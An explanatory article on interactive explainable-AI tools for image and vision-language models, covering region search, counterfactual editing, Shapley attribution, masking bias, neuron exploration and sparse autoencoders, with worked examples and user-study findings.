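# Interactive explanation systems for vision and multimodal models

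## What an interactive explanation is

An interactive explanation system is a tool for examining how an AI model handles images. Users can mark part of an image, select a component inside the model, alter the image or type a question, and the display changes in response. These tools belong to explainable AI (XAI), a research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learned models understandable to people. Most of its explanations for images are static pictures, lists or charts that users cannot question or alter.

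*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that mislabels a photo of a Cardinal as a Summer Tanager, another red bird. The classifier divides the photo into a 7 by 7 grid and compares the squares with those from the 50 most similar training photos. For this photo, it relied only on squares covering the bird's body. A static explanation only shows some of those squares beside their matches in five Summer Tanager photos. A birder will probably want to know whether including the beak would change the label, since a cardinal's thick beak is one of the easier ways to tell the two species apart. In the interactive version, the user adds the squares that cover the beak, the classifier repeats its comparison, and the label changes to Cardinal.

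### How an image model works

These tools are easier to follow with some knowledge of how a model gets from pixels to a label. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, now a common design. The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. At this stage, each patch is still a list of raw colour values (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colour channels = 768 numbers).

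The model then turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patch from then on. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the model multiplies the raw list by a matrix learned in training, then adds a second list that encodes the patch's position. Without the second list, the model could not distinguish a patch in the top left corner from an identical one at the bottom.

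The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer into a new set. A unit in a layer is called a neuron, and the number it produces for a given image is its activation. In convolutional networks, an older design still in wide use, "neuron" often means a channel, which applies one small filter across the whole image.

Transformer layers also mix information between patches. After a few layers, the activations at the beak's position also contain information about the wing and the background. So when a user marks a patch and the tool uses activations from deep inside the model, those activations don't represent only the marked pixels, although the screen may suggest they do.

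Vision-language models, which take images and text together, add one more stage. According to *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026), these models usually convert the image into a sequence of "visual tokens", insert them among the text tokens, and process both through the same layers. A tool can therefore also inspect the activations at image positions inside the language model.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that one neuron frequently responds to several different things and that, according to a widely held hypothesis, models contain many more features than neurons. This is why researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of learned features, few of them active at once. A learned feature is often easier to name than a neuron.

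### Static explanations and what users say is wrong with them

Three static forms of explanation recur in work on images. A heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the areas a method scores as important. A concept explanation lists human-named properties with a score for each, such as +2.7 for "wings". A prototype explanation draws a box around part of the photo and pairs it with a part of a training photo that the model treats as similar. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) groups the complaints about all three into information overload, the semantic-pixel gap and limited exploration.

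The evidence for overload is fairly concrete. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a study in which 125 online participants saw either explanations built from 8, 16 or 32 concepts or a set of example images. Those given concepts had to mark which ones were present in each photo. They found 71.7% of the concepts present when given 8 but only 56.8% when given 32, and the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. This extra work gave little advantage over looking at example images. Applying the explanation to the concepts participants had marked gave the model's actual output about 64% of the time, compared with 60% for participants who saw example images. Some existing methods use a vocabulary of 1,197 concepts, far more than the study tested.

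The semantic-pixel gap is the difficulty of connecting image regions with the things they depict. A list of concepts that includes "long beak" does not show where the beak is, and a heatmap with a red blob over the head does not show whether the head's colour, shape or texture mattered. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, who looked at mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. A common remark about the heatmaps was "It's just highlighting the bird." The scores attached to concepts also puzzled users, and one asked whether 1.7 was good.

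Limited exploration is the complaint that users can't follow up on an explanation. One Merlin user asked about a highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Another wanted to know whether a heatmap would lead anyone to take a different photo. A few were already experimenting without a special tool, trimming a sound recording or removing the location to see whether the identification changed. In the interviews behind *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), people who build or use such models professionally also called the lack of interactivity a significant shortcoming of existing techniques.

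One problem with a fixed heatmap is that it does not show which question it answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and from the coarser "Why Dog?". Each question can require a different map of the same photo, so a reader may mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

Designers can address some of these problems without interaction. They can avoid much of the overload by showing 8 concepts instead of 32, and they can print labels on a heatmap. Only the wish to explore requires interaction, because nobody can prepare answers to every "what if" question in advance.

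### A working definition

*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang et al., 2026), a proposed blueprint for building these systems, defines an explanation as interactive when the user's actions in response to it can change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests. This definition is deliberately broad, covering both a slider that hides low-scoring concepts and a tool that reruns the model on an altered photo. An older definition by Sokol and Flach, quoted in *ReasonX* (2026), is stricter. It requires that users be able to "tweak, tune and personalise" the explanation and so guide it towards their own questions.

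The idea is older than most of the tools. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) sketches a dialogue about a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. The user asks for an explanation of one prediction, then edits the background out of the photo, resubmits it and checks the explanation again. Resubmitting the photo gives the user a second prediction to compare with the first, which a better-presented heatmap would not.

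Labarta and colleagues also adopt computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's distinction between explanatory interfaces, which aim to convey one explanation, and exploratory interfaces, which let the user probe, compare and refine. This distinction does not quite match the one between static and interactive interfaces. For example, a heatmap that names each bird part under the cursor is interactive but still conveys a single explanation.

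The table gives the basic actions, with examples from bird classifiers and other image models.

| Action | What the user does | What happens in return |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Marks patches, or picks a neuron | The classifier repeats its comparison with those patches, or the tool shows images that activate the neuron strongly |
| Filter | Moves a slider | Items with low scores disappear from view |
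| Reveal detail | Hovers over a region or a concept | The name of the bird part appears, or a dot marks its place in the photo |
| Edit | Changes a red wing to blue | The display shows the prediction and explanation for the altered photo |
| Search | Types a word such as "watermark" | The tool lists the neurons whose embeddings lie closest to that of the word |
| Steer | Raises or lowers an activation | The model completes its calculation with the changed value |
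| Ask | Puts a follow-up question in words | The system replies with text or a further explanation |

Filtering and revealing detail rearrange information the system already has. Editing and steering make the model compute something new, so a user can test a guess with them. A counterfactual edit changes the input to see whether the prediction changes. Steering changes activations inside the model for the same purpose. In SemanticLens, which Labarta and colleagues use as their example, the user sets a number m between −1 and 1 for a chosen neuron, and the system replaces the neuron's activation a with a(1 + m). Setting m to −1 switches the neuron off. In their demonstration, adding the word "regular" to a photo of a melanoma caused a skin-lesion model to misclassify it. The neuron that contributed most responded to text in images, and switching it off restored the melanoma prediction.

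Interactive designs are now common in research, although the proportion depends on which papers are counted. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers published since 2013 and counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones. Its search required the word "interface" or some form of "interact", which must favour interactive designs. The review also covers much more than vision tools, with 61 papers on tables of data and only 26 on images. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) found a nearly even split, 44 to 42, in a set of papers that includes work on search engines and recommendation systems.

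### Four outcomes

The Cappuccio review also found that researchers measured trust most often, in 33 papers, then understandability, in 30. Satisfaction was measured in 20 papers and task performance in 14. A claim that an interactive explanation "works" could therefore refer to any of these four outcomes.

Preference is whether people like, trust or feel satisfied with a tool, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Understanding is whether people know how the model behaves, which researchers can test by asking them to predict its output. Decision accuracy is how often people reach the right answer with the model's help, including by rejecting its output when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance. Faithfulness, a property of the explanation rather than the person, is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computes.

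Preference is the easiest of these to measure and to misread. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. After each practice case, a third of them got useful explanations, a third got empty ones with no new information, and a third got none. The first two groups were equally satisfied, but on a later test without help, those who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones. They also earned significantly more in accuracy bonuses than people who had no explanations, though the difference in average error between those two groups was not significant. The task involved no images, but satisfaction is a weak measure in any field if people rate empty explanations as highly as useful ones.

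Liking can even fall as understanding rises. In the user studies of *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), the better non-experts understood biased models, the less they trusted them. A good explanation of a bad model should have this effect, but a study that measured only trust would have counted the explanation as a failure.

Understanding does not guarantee better decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photos of meals with a simulated AI's advice about fat content. Participants in one experiment predicted what the AI would say, and those in another judged the fat content themselves with the AI's recommendation in view. Each experiment compared two kinds of explanation, similar example photos and a list of recognised ingredients. People predicting the AI preferred and trusted the examples more.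 Those making their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, even though they caught the AI's errors better with the examples. This mismatch probably arises because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it.

No rating or quiz can establish that an explanation is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) states that a heatmap should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. People cannot check this by looking at the map. The paper recounts earlier tests in which some heatmap methods were insensitive to the model's parameters, and others in which several methods ranked image regions hardly better than chance. A map that neatly covers the bird is plausible, meaning that it satisfies people, but it may not be faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought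 Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in separating the two. A model's accuracy does not show that its explanations are faithful either. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), networks were good at predicting how authentic people would find an image, but their heatmaps did not identify the visual cues behind the human judgments.

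Faithfulness doesn't guarantee the other three either. A complete printout of a model's activations would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. The cardinal example is less extreme. The classifier computes its label from the selected squares, so the display accurately shows at least that step. We can't assume the same of a heatmap calculated afterwards for an ordinary network. A user who adds the beak and sees the label change has learned something true about the classifier, but now has two labels for one bird and must be able to tell a cardinal from a tanager to choose between them.

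## Tools that start from a chosen image region

In the cardinal example, the classifier recalculated its label from the squares the user picked. Few classifiers can do this, so most tools that let users mark a region instead search for other regions that the model represents similarly, remove the region and rerun the model, or calculate how much the region contributed to the output.

### What does the model treat as similar?

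*Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) introduced Visual Feature Search, a tool that works with most convolutional networks and vision transformers. The user highlights part of an image, and the tool finds the parts of other images that the model represents most similarly. The aim is to learn what the model treats as alike, so an odd match is useful information. Image search engines use much the same technique, but to find pictures that people would consider alike.

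The user first chooses a layer of the model and a collection of images to search. For each image, the layer produces a grid of cells with a list of activations in each. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used network, a 224 by 224 photo becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers per cell. The search then takes five steps:

1. The tool shrinks the highlighted area to the size of the grid. This gives a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for every cell.
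2. It multiplies the activations in each cell by the mask's value, which sets everything outside the highlight to zero.
3. It crops away the outer rows and columns that contain only zeros and flattens the rest into one long list, the query. A highlight that fills 2 by 3 cells gives a list of 12,288 numbers.
4. It slides the mask across the stored grid of every image in the collection, making a list of the same length at each position.
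5. It scores each of these lists by its cosine similarity to the query and displays the regions with the highest scores.

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the query is (3, 1, 2, 0). Against (6, 2, 4, 0) it scores 1.0. Against (0, 2, 0, 1) the products add up to 2 and the lengths are about 3.74 and 2.24, so the score is 2/8.37, or about 0.24. The first candidate's activations are twice as strong as the query's, but it gets a perfect score because the measure compares only proportions. A region that activates the same neurons faintly can therefore score the same as one that activates them strongly.

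The flattening also means that the tool compares each cell of the query with the cell in the same position in each candidate, so a bird facing left may be a poor match for the same bird facing right.

The tool calculates activations for the whole image collection in advance, so it only has to compare them when the user highlights a region. Ulrich and Fong run the comparisons as a convolution, which graphics processors perform very quickly. Searching 50,000 images took 0.26 seconds on average, fast enough for a user to try one highlight after another.

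In their chest X-ray demonstration, Ulrich and Fong used a scan that the classifier had correctly diagnosed as showing cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. When they highlighted the heart, the closest matches were hearts of other patients with the condition, but when they highlighted the right lung, the matches had mixed diagnoses. The two sets of matches looked only slightly different on screen. Plotting the scores of the whole dataset gave clearer evidence. X-rays showing cardiomegaly tended to score higher than those without it when the heart was the query, but the two groups had virtually identical scores when the lung was the query.

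We would expect this result from a classifier that uses the heart to diagnose cardiomegaly. But enlarged hearts look alike, so a network that encodes size or shape would probably group them even if its final layer didn't use that information. The comparison also starts from a single patient. Ulrich and Fong describe the tool as qualitative and say that users should pair it with quantitative analysis.

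Some of their other searches gave less predictable results. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, matched part of a mosque photo with other mosques, but matched a sketch of a mosque with images of similar texture. Another network, trained on photos without human faces or bodies, still matched a face with other faces.

Newer tools apply the same measure to stronger models. One is DINOv3, which *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2026) presents as a general-purpose vision model whose detailed features work well on many tasks without further training. In an app hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user clicks on an object and sees a heatmap of how similar every patch is to the clicked one. Before colouring the map, the app rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0. The highest is always 1, because the clicked patch is compared with itself. If the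 lowest score is 0.8 in a photo of a lawn and 0.1 in a busier photo, the patches with those scores get the same colour. The colours therefore rank patches within one photo and can't be compared between photos.

Matching patches across photos can also mislead, because part of a high similarity score may have nothing to do with what the two regions depict. Cuttano (2026) reports in *INSID3* that DINOv3's similarities between unrelated images contain systematic activations.

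EmbedVision, the interface in *P3CA* (2026), uses principal component analysis to reduce long embeddings to the few directions in which they vary most. The user draws a region, sees a map based on it, and checks whether the same structure appears elsewhere in the image or in the map for the whole image. EmbedVision saves the calculation and display settings and can reapply both to another image, which makes comparisons between images more consistent.

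A highlighted region is also an ambiguous query, since the user might care about its texture, its shape or one small object inside it. *Patch-based Querying Identifies Structures of Interest in Electron Microscopy* (2026) addresses this by accepting both positive and negative examples and comparing each patch with its nearest neighbours in both sets. The tumour search in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) checks whether the patches inside the marked region resemble one another and, if they don't, groups them and makes a separate query from each group. The pathologist gets a ranked list of archive cases with their diagnoses, and can open the matching patches from any case at their original place on the slide. These are search tools for scientists and doctors, like the older SMILY for pathologists, but a tool for explaining models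 could also accept negative examples and split a varied region into separate queries.

### What does the model detect there?

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) describes image regions in words, whereas a search leaves the user to guess what the matching regions have in common. The method converts an existing network into a concept bottleneck model, which scores named concepts and then classifies the image from those scores. To teach the model where concepts occur, the method draws a red circle at 49 positions on every training image, one at a time. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, scores every concept against each circled version, and a new layer learns to reproduce those scores.

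The user can click on a point, draw a box or paint a free-form mask. The system adds up each concept's activation inside the marked area and lists the strongest concepts. In a child's drawing, for example, it described the dress as a fabric-like material and the grass as a field or lawn. The concept maps have only 7 by 7 cells before the system enlarges them to the size of the image, so a precise outline will not produce an equally precise answer.

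Users can also edit the concepts. In one demonstration, the classifier labelled a photo of traffic lights as a parking meter. Marking the lights showed that the classifier mainly detected sign-related concepts in that region. Benou and Riklin Raviv raised two concepts there, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", and the label changed to traffic light.

The edit shows that a fairly small increase in the two concepts was enough to change the classifier's answer. The final layer is a weighted sum in which both concepts already counted in favour of traffic lights, so raising them had to raise that class's score. The result therefore doesn't establish that the classifier originally failed because it mistook the lights for signs. Benou and Riklin Raviv also mention street-related features elsewhere in the photo that pointed towards a parking meter.

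### What if the region were gone?

Users can also change the photo itself. Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation*, built a browser tool that lets the user paint over part of a photo, then fills the gap to match the surroundings using an inpainting algorithm. The classifier runs again almost immediately, and its top five labels appear below the edited photo for comparison with the original five. Earlier researchers had tested classifiers by placing grey squares over random parts of an image. This tool lets the user remove a whole object and leave an image that still looks like a photo.

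The classifier correctly labelled a photo of cars driving past moored boats as "dock". When the user replaced the boats' masts with sky, the label changed to "ocean liner". Removing a person from a photo of a water bottle changed the label to "concert". The classifier still labelled a photo of a baseball player correctly after the user removed the ball, glove and base, though the probabilities changed.

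The baseball result is easier to interpret because the classifier did not need those three objects, regardless of how the fill changed the picture. The dock result could mean that the classifier relied on masts, or that the fill left marks resembling part of a ship. A simple control would be to paint out an equally large area elsewhere and check whether the label changes.

Inpainting has improved a great deal since then. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method for removing one object from a photo. It enlarges the object's mask slightly to include leftover pixels around the edge, then fills the hole with an inpainting network that is given a crop of the surroundings. The method skips difficult cases by requiring that the object cover between 1.5% and 20% of the image, stay clear of the border and barely overlap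 with anything else. Users of an interactive tool aren't limited to such objects, and may well ask about one that fills half the frame.

Tools such as *ClickRemoval* (2026) now remove an object after a few clicks, using a diffusion model (an image generator that starts from noise and gradually cleans it up). ClickRemoval is for photo editing, but a developer could connect a similar tool to a classifier. Generative editors can also change parts of the image that the user didn't ask them to change. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which uses such editors to test vision-language models, therefore checks each edit. Its method outlines the area that should change, aligns the edited image with the original and counts the changed pixels inside and outside the outline. A valid edit has enough change inside and very little outside. The procedure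 is automatic, but an interactive tool could show users both pixel counts.

Instead of erasing a region, a tool can repaint it so that the classifier gives a different label. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, show what goes wrong when such a tool can repaint anything. An existing method changed a classifier's label for a photo from "jay" to "bulbul", another bird, by altering the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody could tell from the result which change had mattered. Their own method requires that

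(1 − R) ⊙ x = (1 − R) ⊙ x*

where x* is the original image, x is the edited one, R is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In other words, every pixel outside the region stays as it was. Inside the region, a generative model paints realistic content, guided by the classifier's gradients, which show what changes would raise the score of the target class.

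Sobieski and colleagues added a brush so that users could choose the region. Repainting only the paws or only the snout with a tiger's colouring could change the label from "cat" to "tiger". In a photo of two cucumbers, changing only one of them into a zucchini was enough to change the label.

These label changes are weak evidence that the classifier normally relies on the region the user picked, because editing almost any region of similar size may work as well. In a larger test, Sobieski and colleagues paired photos with randomly chosen free-form masks covering 10% to 30% of the image. The method still produced the target label in 88% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the class pair and mask size. What the method paints in the region is probably more informative, because it indicates which features the classifier associates with the target class.

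Other tools select the region automatically. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to find the areas that matter most for the decision and edits only those. This helps users who have no region in mind, but they can't use it to ask about a different part of the photo.

### How much credit does the region deserve?

Removing regions one at a time can be misleading when two of them carry the same information. If a cat's face and its body are each enough for the label "cat", hiding either one changes little, and a user might conclude that neither matters. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by averaging a region's effect over every combination of the other regions. For an image divided into a set N of n regions, the credit of region i is

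φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of regions that does not include i. v(S) is the model's output when only the regions in S are visible, so the second bracket is the change in output from also revealing region i. The first bracket weights that change by the chance that exactly the regions in S come before i if we reveal all n regions in random order.

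Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.8 with only the face visible, 0.7 with only the body visible and 0.9 with both visible. Starting from the complete image, hiding the face lowers the probability by only 0.2, and hiding the body lowers it by 0.1. The face's Shapley value is the average of its effect when it is revealed first (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7) and when it is revealed second (0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2), which is 0.45. The same calculation gives the body 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference in probability between the complete image and the fully hidden one. Shapley values add up to this difference for any number of regions.

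Testing every combination of regions takes a lot of computation, because n regions have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten regions require 1,024 runs of the model, and the squares of a 7 by 7 grid would require more than 560 trillion. Tools therefore divide the image into a few meaningful segments and often approximate the result. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) randomly samples only from a segment's neighbours, meaning those that touch it or belong to the same concept.

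*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) applies the idea to models that answer questions in free text. A segmentation model first outlines the objects in the photo. PixelSHAP then hides objects, alone and in sampled combinations, and asks the vision-language model the same question each time. A written answer has no class probability, so v is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the original one. An object gets a lot of credit if hiding it changes the answer. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

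PixelSHAP took about 15 to 74 seconds per image, depending on the model, which is slow for interactive exploration. Goldshmidt lists an interactive interface as future work, but users can already get new attributions for the same photo by asking a different question.

Goldshmidt also compared three ways of hiding an object. Covering its exact outline leaves a silhouette that is often enough for the model to identify the object. A rectangular box conceals the shape but may cover parts of neighbouring objects. The third method uses the box but leaves the neighbours visible. The table shows how often the object with the most credit was the one the question was about.

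| Model | Exact outline | Box | Box with neighbours visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

Always choosing the object nearest the centre of the photo would have been right 37.5% of the time. The third option beat this by 12 to 30 percentage points and was the best of the three for every model, though only barely for LLaVA. However, GPT-4o wrote the questions and named the object each one was about, so the scores measure agreement with a sensible reading of the question. If a model answered from the background, PixelSHAP would be marked wrong even if its credits were accurate.

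### Why the fill matters

Tools that remove a region or compute its Shapley value have to fill it with replacement pixels, because a classifier needs a value for every pixel. The classifier's output then reflects the replacement as well as the loss of the original region.

Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, found this problem in a classifier for breast ultrasound images. Benign tumours look rather like the black blocks that tools commonly use to hide regions. Given an entirely black image, the classifier predicted "benign" with 96% probability.

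This distorts the Shapley credits, which add up to the output for the complete image minus the output for the fully hidden one. For the label "benign", the hidden image scores 0.96, so the credits for all regions can total at most 0.04, even if the classifier recognises the tumour perfectly. If one region gets more than that, others must have negative credit. For the label "malignant", credits can be too high, because blacking out any region may push the prediction towards "benign". A region can then receive credit for malignancy merely because it isn't black.

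Kong and colleagues replaced the black fill with random pixels whose average and spread match those of the dataset. This removes the resemblance to a benign tumour. But an image of random pixels is not a real scan either, so it is still necessary to check what the classifier predicts when the fill covers the whole image.

The problem also occurs outside ultrasound. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. Across many scans, masking consistently shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when they left the central patches most likely to contain the tumour unmasked. They call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing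 how often the model predicts each class on masked and unmasked images. If masking only removed information, these proportions should stay roughly the same.

One remedy is to fill the masked region with the dataset's average colour or an inpainted background, but average colour gave inconsistent results in these experiments, and inpainting can introduce artefacts. Developers can also retrain the model on masked images, which is expensive and impossible if they can't modify the model, or redesign the model to ignore missing patches.

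Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes much less computation than retraining. They leave the model unchanged and replace its class scores z with Wz + b. They train the matrix W and the vector b on pairs of masked and unmasked images, to make the corrected prediction for the masked image match the original prediction for the complete one. This reduced the bias caused by masking and often did better than retraining. But the explanation then describes the corrected model, which is not quite the one the user asked about. The training also rewards keeping the original label whether the mask hides background or important evidence, such as a tumour, so it might suppress some real effects of losing evidence. The correction also requires access to the model's class scores, which some commercial services don't provide.

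Interactive tools have an advantage because users can repeat a test with a different fill for the chosen region. If painting the region black changes the label but filling it with plausible background does not, the black paint is a more likely cause of the change than the loss of the region's original content.

### What demonstrations can establish

When a user of the 2018 tool paints out the masts, the classifier's label changes from "dock" to "ocean liner", and anyone with the same model and image can confirm this. A single case like this is enough to disprove a general claim, such as that the classifier can recognise a dock whatever the boats look like. The baseball photo likewise disproves the claim that the classifier always needs a ball or a glove.

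One case can't show how common such behaviour is. Developers choose striking examples for their papers, and neither the 2018 tool nor the parking-meter correction comes with a count of how often similar edits had no effect. The chest X-ray demonstration gives better evidence of frequency because its plots cover the whole dataset, although they still start from one scan. An equivalent test of an erasing tool would remove the same kind of object from hundreds of photos and compare the results with those from removing random areas of the same size.

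Demonstrations also don't show how other people would use these tools. The developers knew their models well and often knew what they were looking for. Someone else might try ten regions and remember only the one that confirmed a suspicion. Neither Cabrera and colleagues nor Ulrich and Fong tested whether using their tools made people better at predicting what a classifier would do or at noticing its mistakes.

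When developers of region-based methods involved other people, they mostly asked for opinions. Benou and Riklin Raviv had 25 people rate whether the images that most activated a concept neuron shared a theme and whether the neuron's label fitted them. The ratings were significantly higher than for neurons in the original network. Kong and colleagues asked five experienced sonographers to rank explanations from seven methods. Kong and colleagues' own method came first most often, an average of 64 times against 56 for the runner-up on a public dataset, and 52 against 40 on a private one. The sonographers saw the scan, the prediction and the correct diagnosis, so their rankings measure how plausible the explanations were rather than how faithful.

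## Tools that start from a neuron or learned feature

Painting out the boats' masts changed the classifier's prediction from "dock" to "ocean liner", but it didn't show what had changed inside the model. Other tools let the user pick a neuron, look at the images that activate it most strongly and, in some cases, raise or lower its activation to see how the output changes.

### Early tools for exploring neurons

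Krishnan and Ramanan (2016), in *Tinkering Under the Hood*, built an interface for what they call "net surgery" on AlexNet, an early convolutional network that classifies photos. Without further training, the user can combine existing neurons into a detector for something the network has no label for, such as a striped car. The image patches that activate one neuron most strongly show stripes, and those for another show the fronts of cars, so the user selects both. The system then searches new photos for regions where the two neurons' scores add up to a high total.

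Participants judged the top ten results for each of four such queries. Precision was 0.93 if a result only had to show one of the chosen concepts, but 0.40 if it had to show all of them. The striped-car query ranked a striped car fourth but also returned zebras, because a very strong response to stripes could make up for a missing car. When Krishnan and Ramanan subtracted a score for animal heads, the zebras' scores fell and the striped car's stayed high.

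Building a detector from neurons is a reasonable test of whether someone has understood them, since a detector made from misread neurons should fail. For example, AlexNet has no label for pedestrians, but a detector made from face, upper-body and lower-body parts found them with an average precision of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for detectors trained on labelled examples.

Net surgery requires the user to find the right neurons among thousands. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) instead gives an overview of a whole layer. The method runs one million ImageNet photos through the classifier InceptionV1 and records the layer's activations at one random position in each photo. The UMAP algorithm places similar sets of activations close together on a flat map. The method divides this map into cells, averages the activations in each cell and generates a picture that would produce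 roughly that average.

Users can browse areas of fur, water or printed text, or display only the cells that support a particular label. For "fireboat", the map of a middle layer highlighted windows, cranes and water. The windows alone supported "streetcar" even more strongly. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* warns that features shared between classes can lead to "strange bugs". For example, a picture of a baseball could change an image's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark". An atlas covers only activations from the sampled photos, so the network may also detect things the atlas doesn't show.

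In 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every neuron in the main layers of several vision models. Each neuron has its own link, so a researcher who thinks a car neuron in InceptionV1 combines a wheel neuron with a window neuron can link to all three, and colleagues can look at them within seconds. The pictures are made in advance, so users can look up neurons but can't change their activations.

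### Neurons with several meanings

Inspecting neurons one at a time works best if each neuron has one meaning, but many are polysemantic, which means they have several. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Polysemantic neurons make experiments hard to interpret. Suppose a user switches off a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, in a photo of a cat sitting on a car bonnet, and the label changes from "car" to something else. The label may have changed because the network lost evidence for the car or because it lost evidence for the cat, and the user can't tell which. Polysemantic neurons also make searching unreliable, because someone looking for car neurons may see many cats among this neuron's top images and skip it.

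A concept can also be spread across many neurons. Krishnan and Ramanan warned against concluding that a network can't recognise wheels just because no single neuron responds to them. If ten neurons each carry part of the evidence for wheels, switching off one may change very little, and a user might wrongly decide that wheels don't matter.

Their interface partly addressed this problem with a two-dimensional map of the patches that activated one neuron. The user could draw a line between two groups of patches, such as left-facing and right-facing bird heads, and the system turned the line into a new detector. Bird detectors built this way identified the direction correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. But the user has to notice each division and draw it by hand.

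### Splitting activations into learned features

A sparse autoencoder does the splitting automatically for a whole layer. Let x be the activations at one image patch, a list of d numbers. The autoencoder calculates

h = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

f = ReLU(h)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrix W_enc turns the d activations into n numbers, where n is much larger than d. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, giving f, the list of feature values. The offset b_enc shifts the point at which each feature becomes active. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, the pattern of activations that the feature adds to the layer. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a fixed offset b_dec.

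Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises differences between the reconstruction and the real activations. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each patch with few active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

A direction can involve many neurons, each of which can also contribute to other directions. The cat-and-car neuron could contribute to one feature with other neurons that respond to cats, and to a different feature with neurons that respond to cars. People name the features after training by looking at the images that activate them.

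Stevens, Chao and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, 2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of two vision transformers, CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Each autoencoder learned from 100 million image patches and turns 768 activations into 24,576 features. The researchers chose λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, partly by inspecting the features that different values produced, so some of the features' clarity may come from that selection.

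In their online demos, the user marks one or more patches of a photo. The tool then takes five steps:

1. It runs the vision transformer to get the activations for each marked patch.
2. It uses the autoencoder to turn each patch's activations into a list of features.
3. It adds up each feature's values across the marked patches.
4. It picks the features with the highest totals.
5. For each of these, it displays the images that activate the feature most strongly.

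When a user marks the wing of a blue jay, for example, the images for the top feature show blue feathers. Each feature has its own set of images, which makes it easier to tell whether they share the wing's colour, texture or shape. The search tool by Ulrich and Fong compares the whole list of activations, so its matches might share any of these.

Adding up the values favours features that are present throughout the selection. A feature with a value of 1 in each of six patches totals 6 and outranks one with a value of 5 in a single patch. A user interested in a small detail should therefore mark only the patches that contain it.

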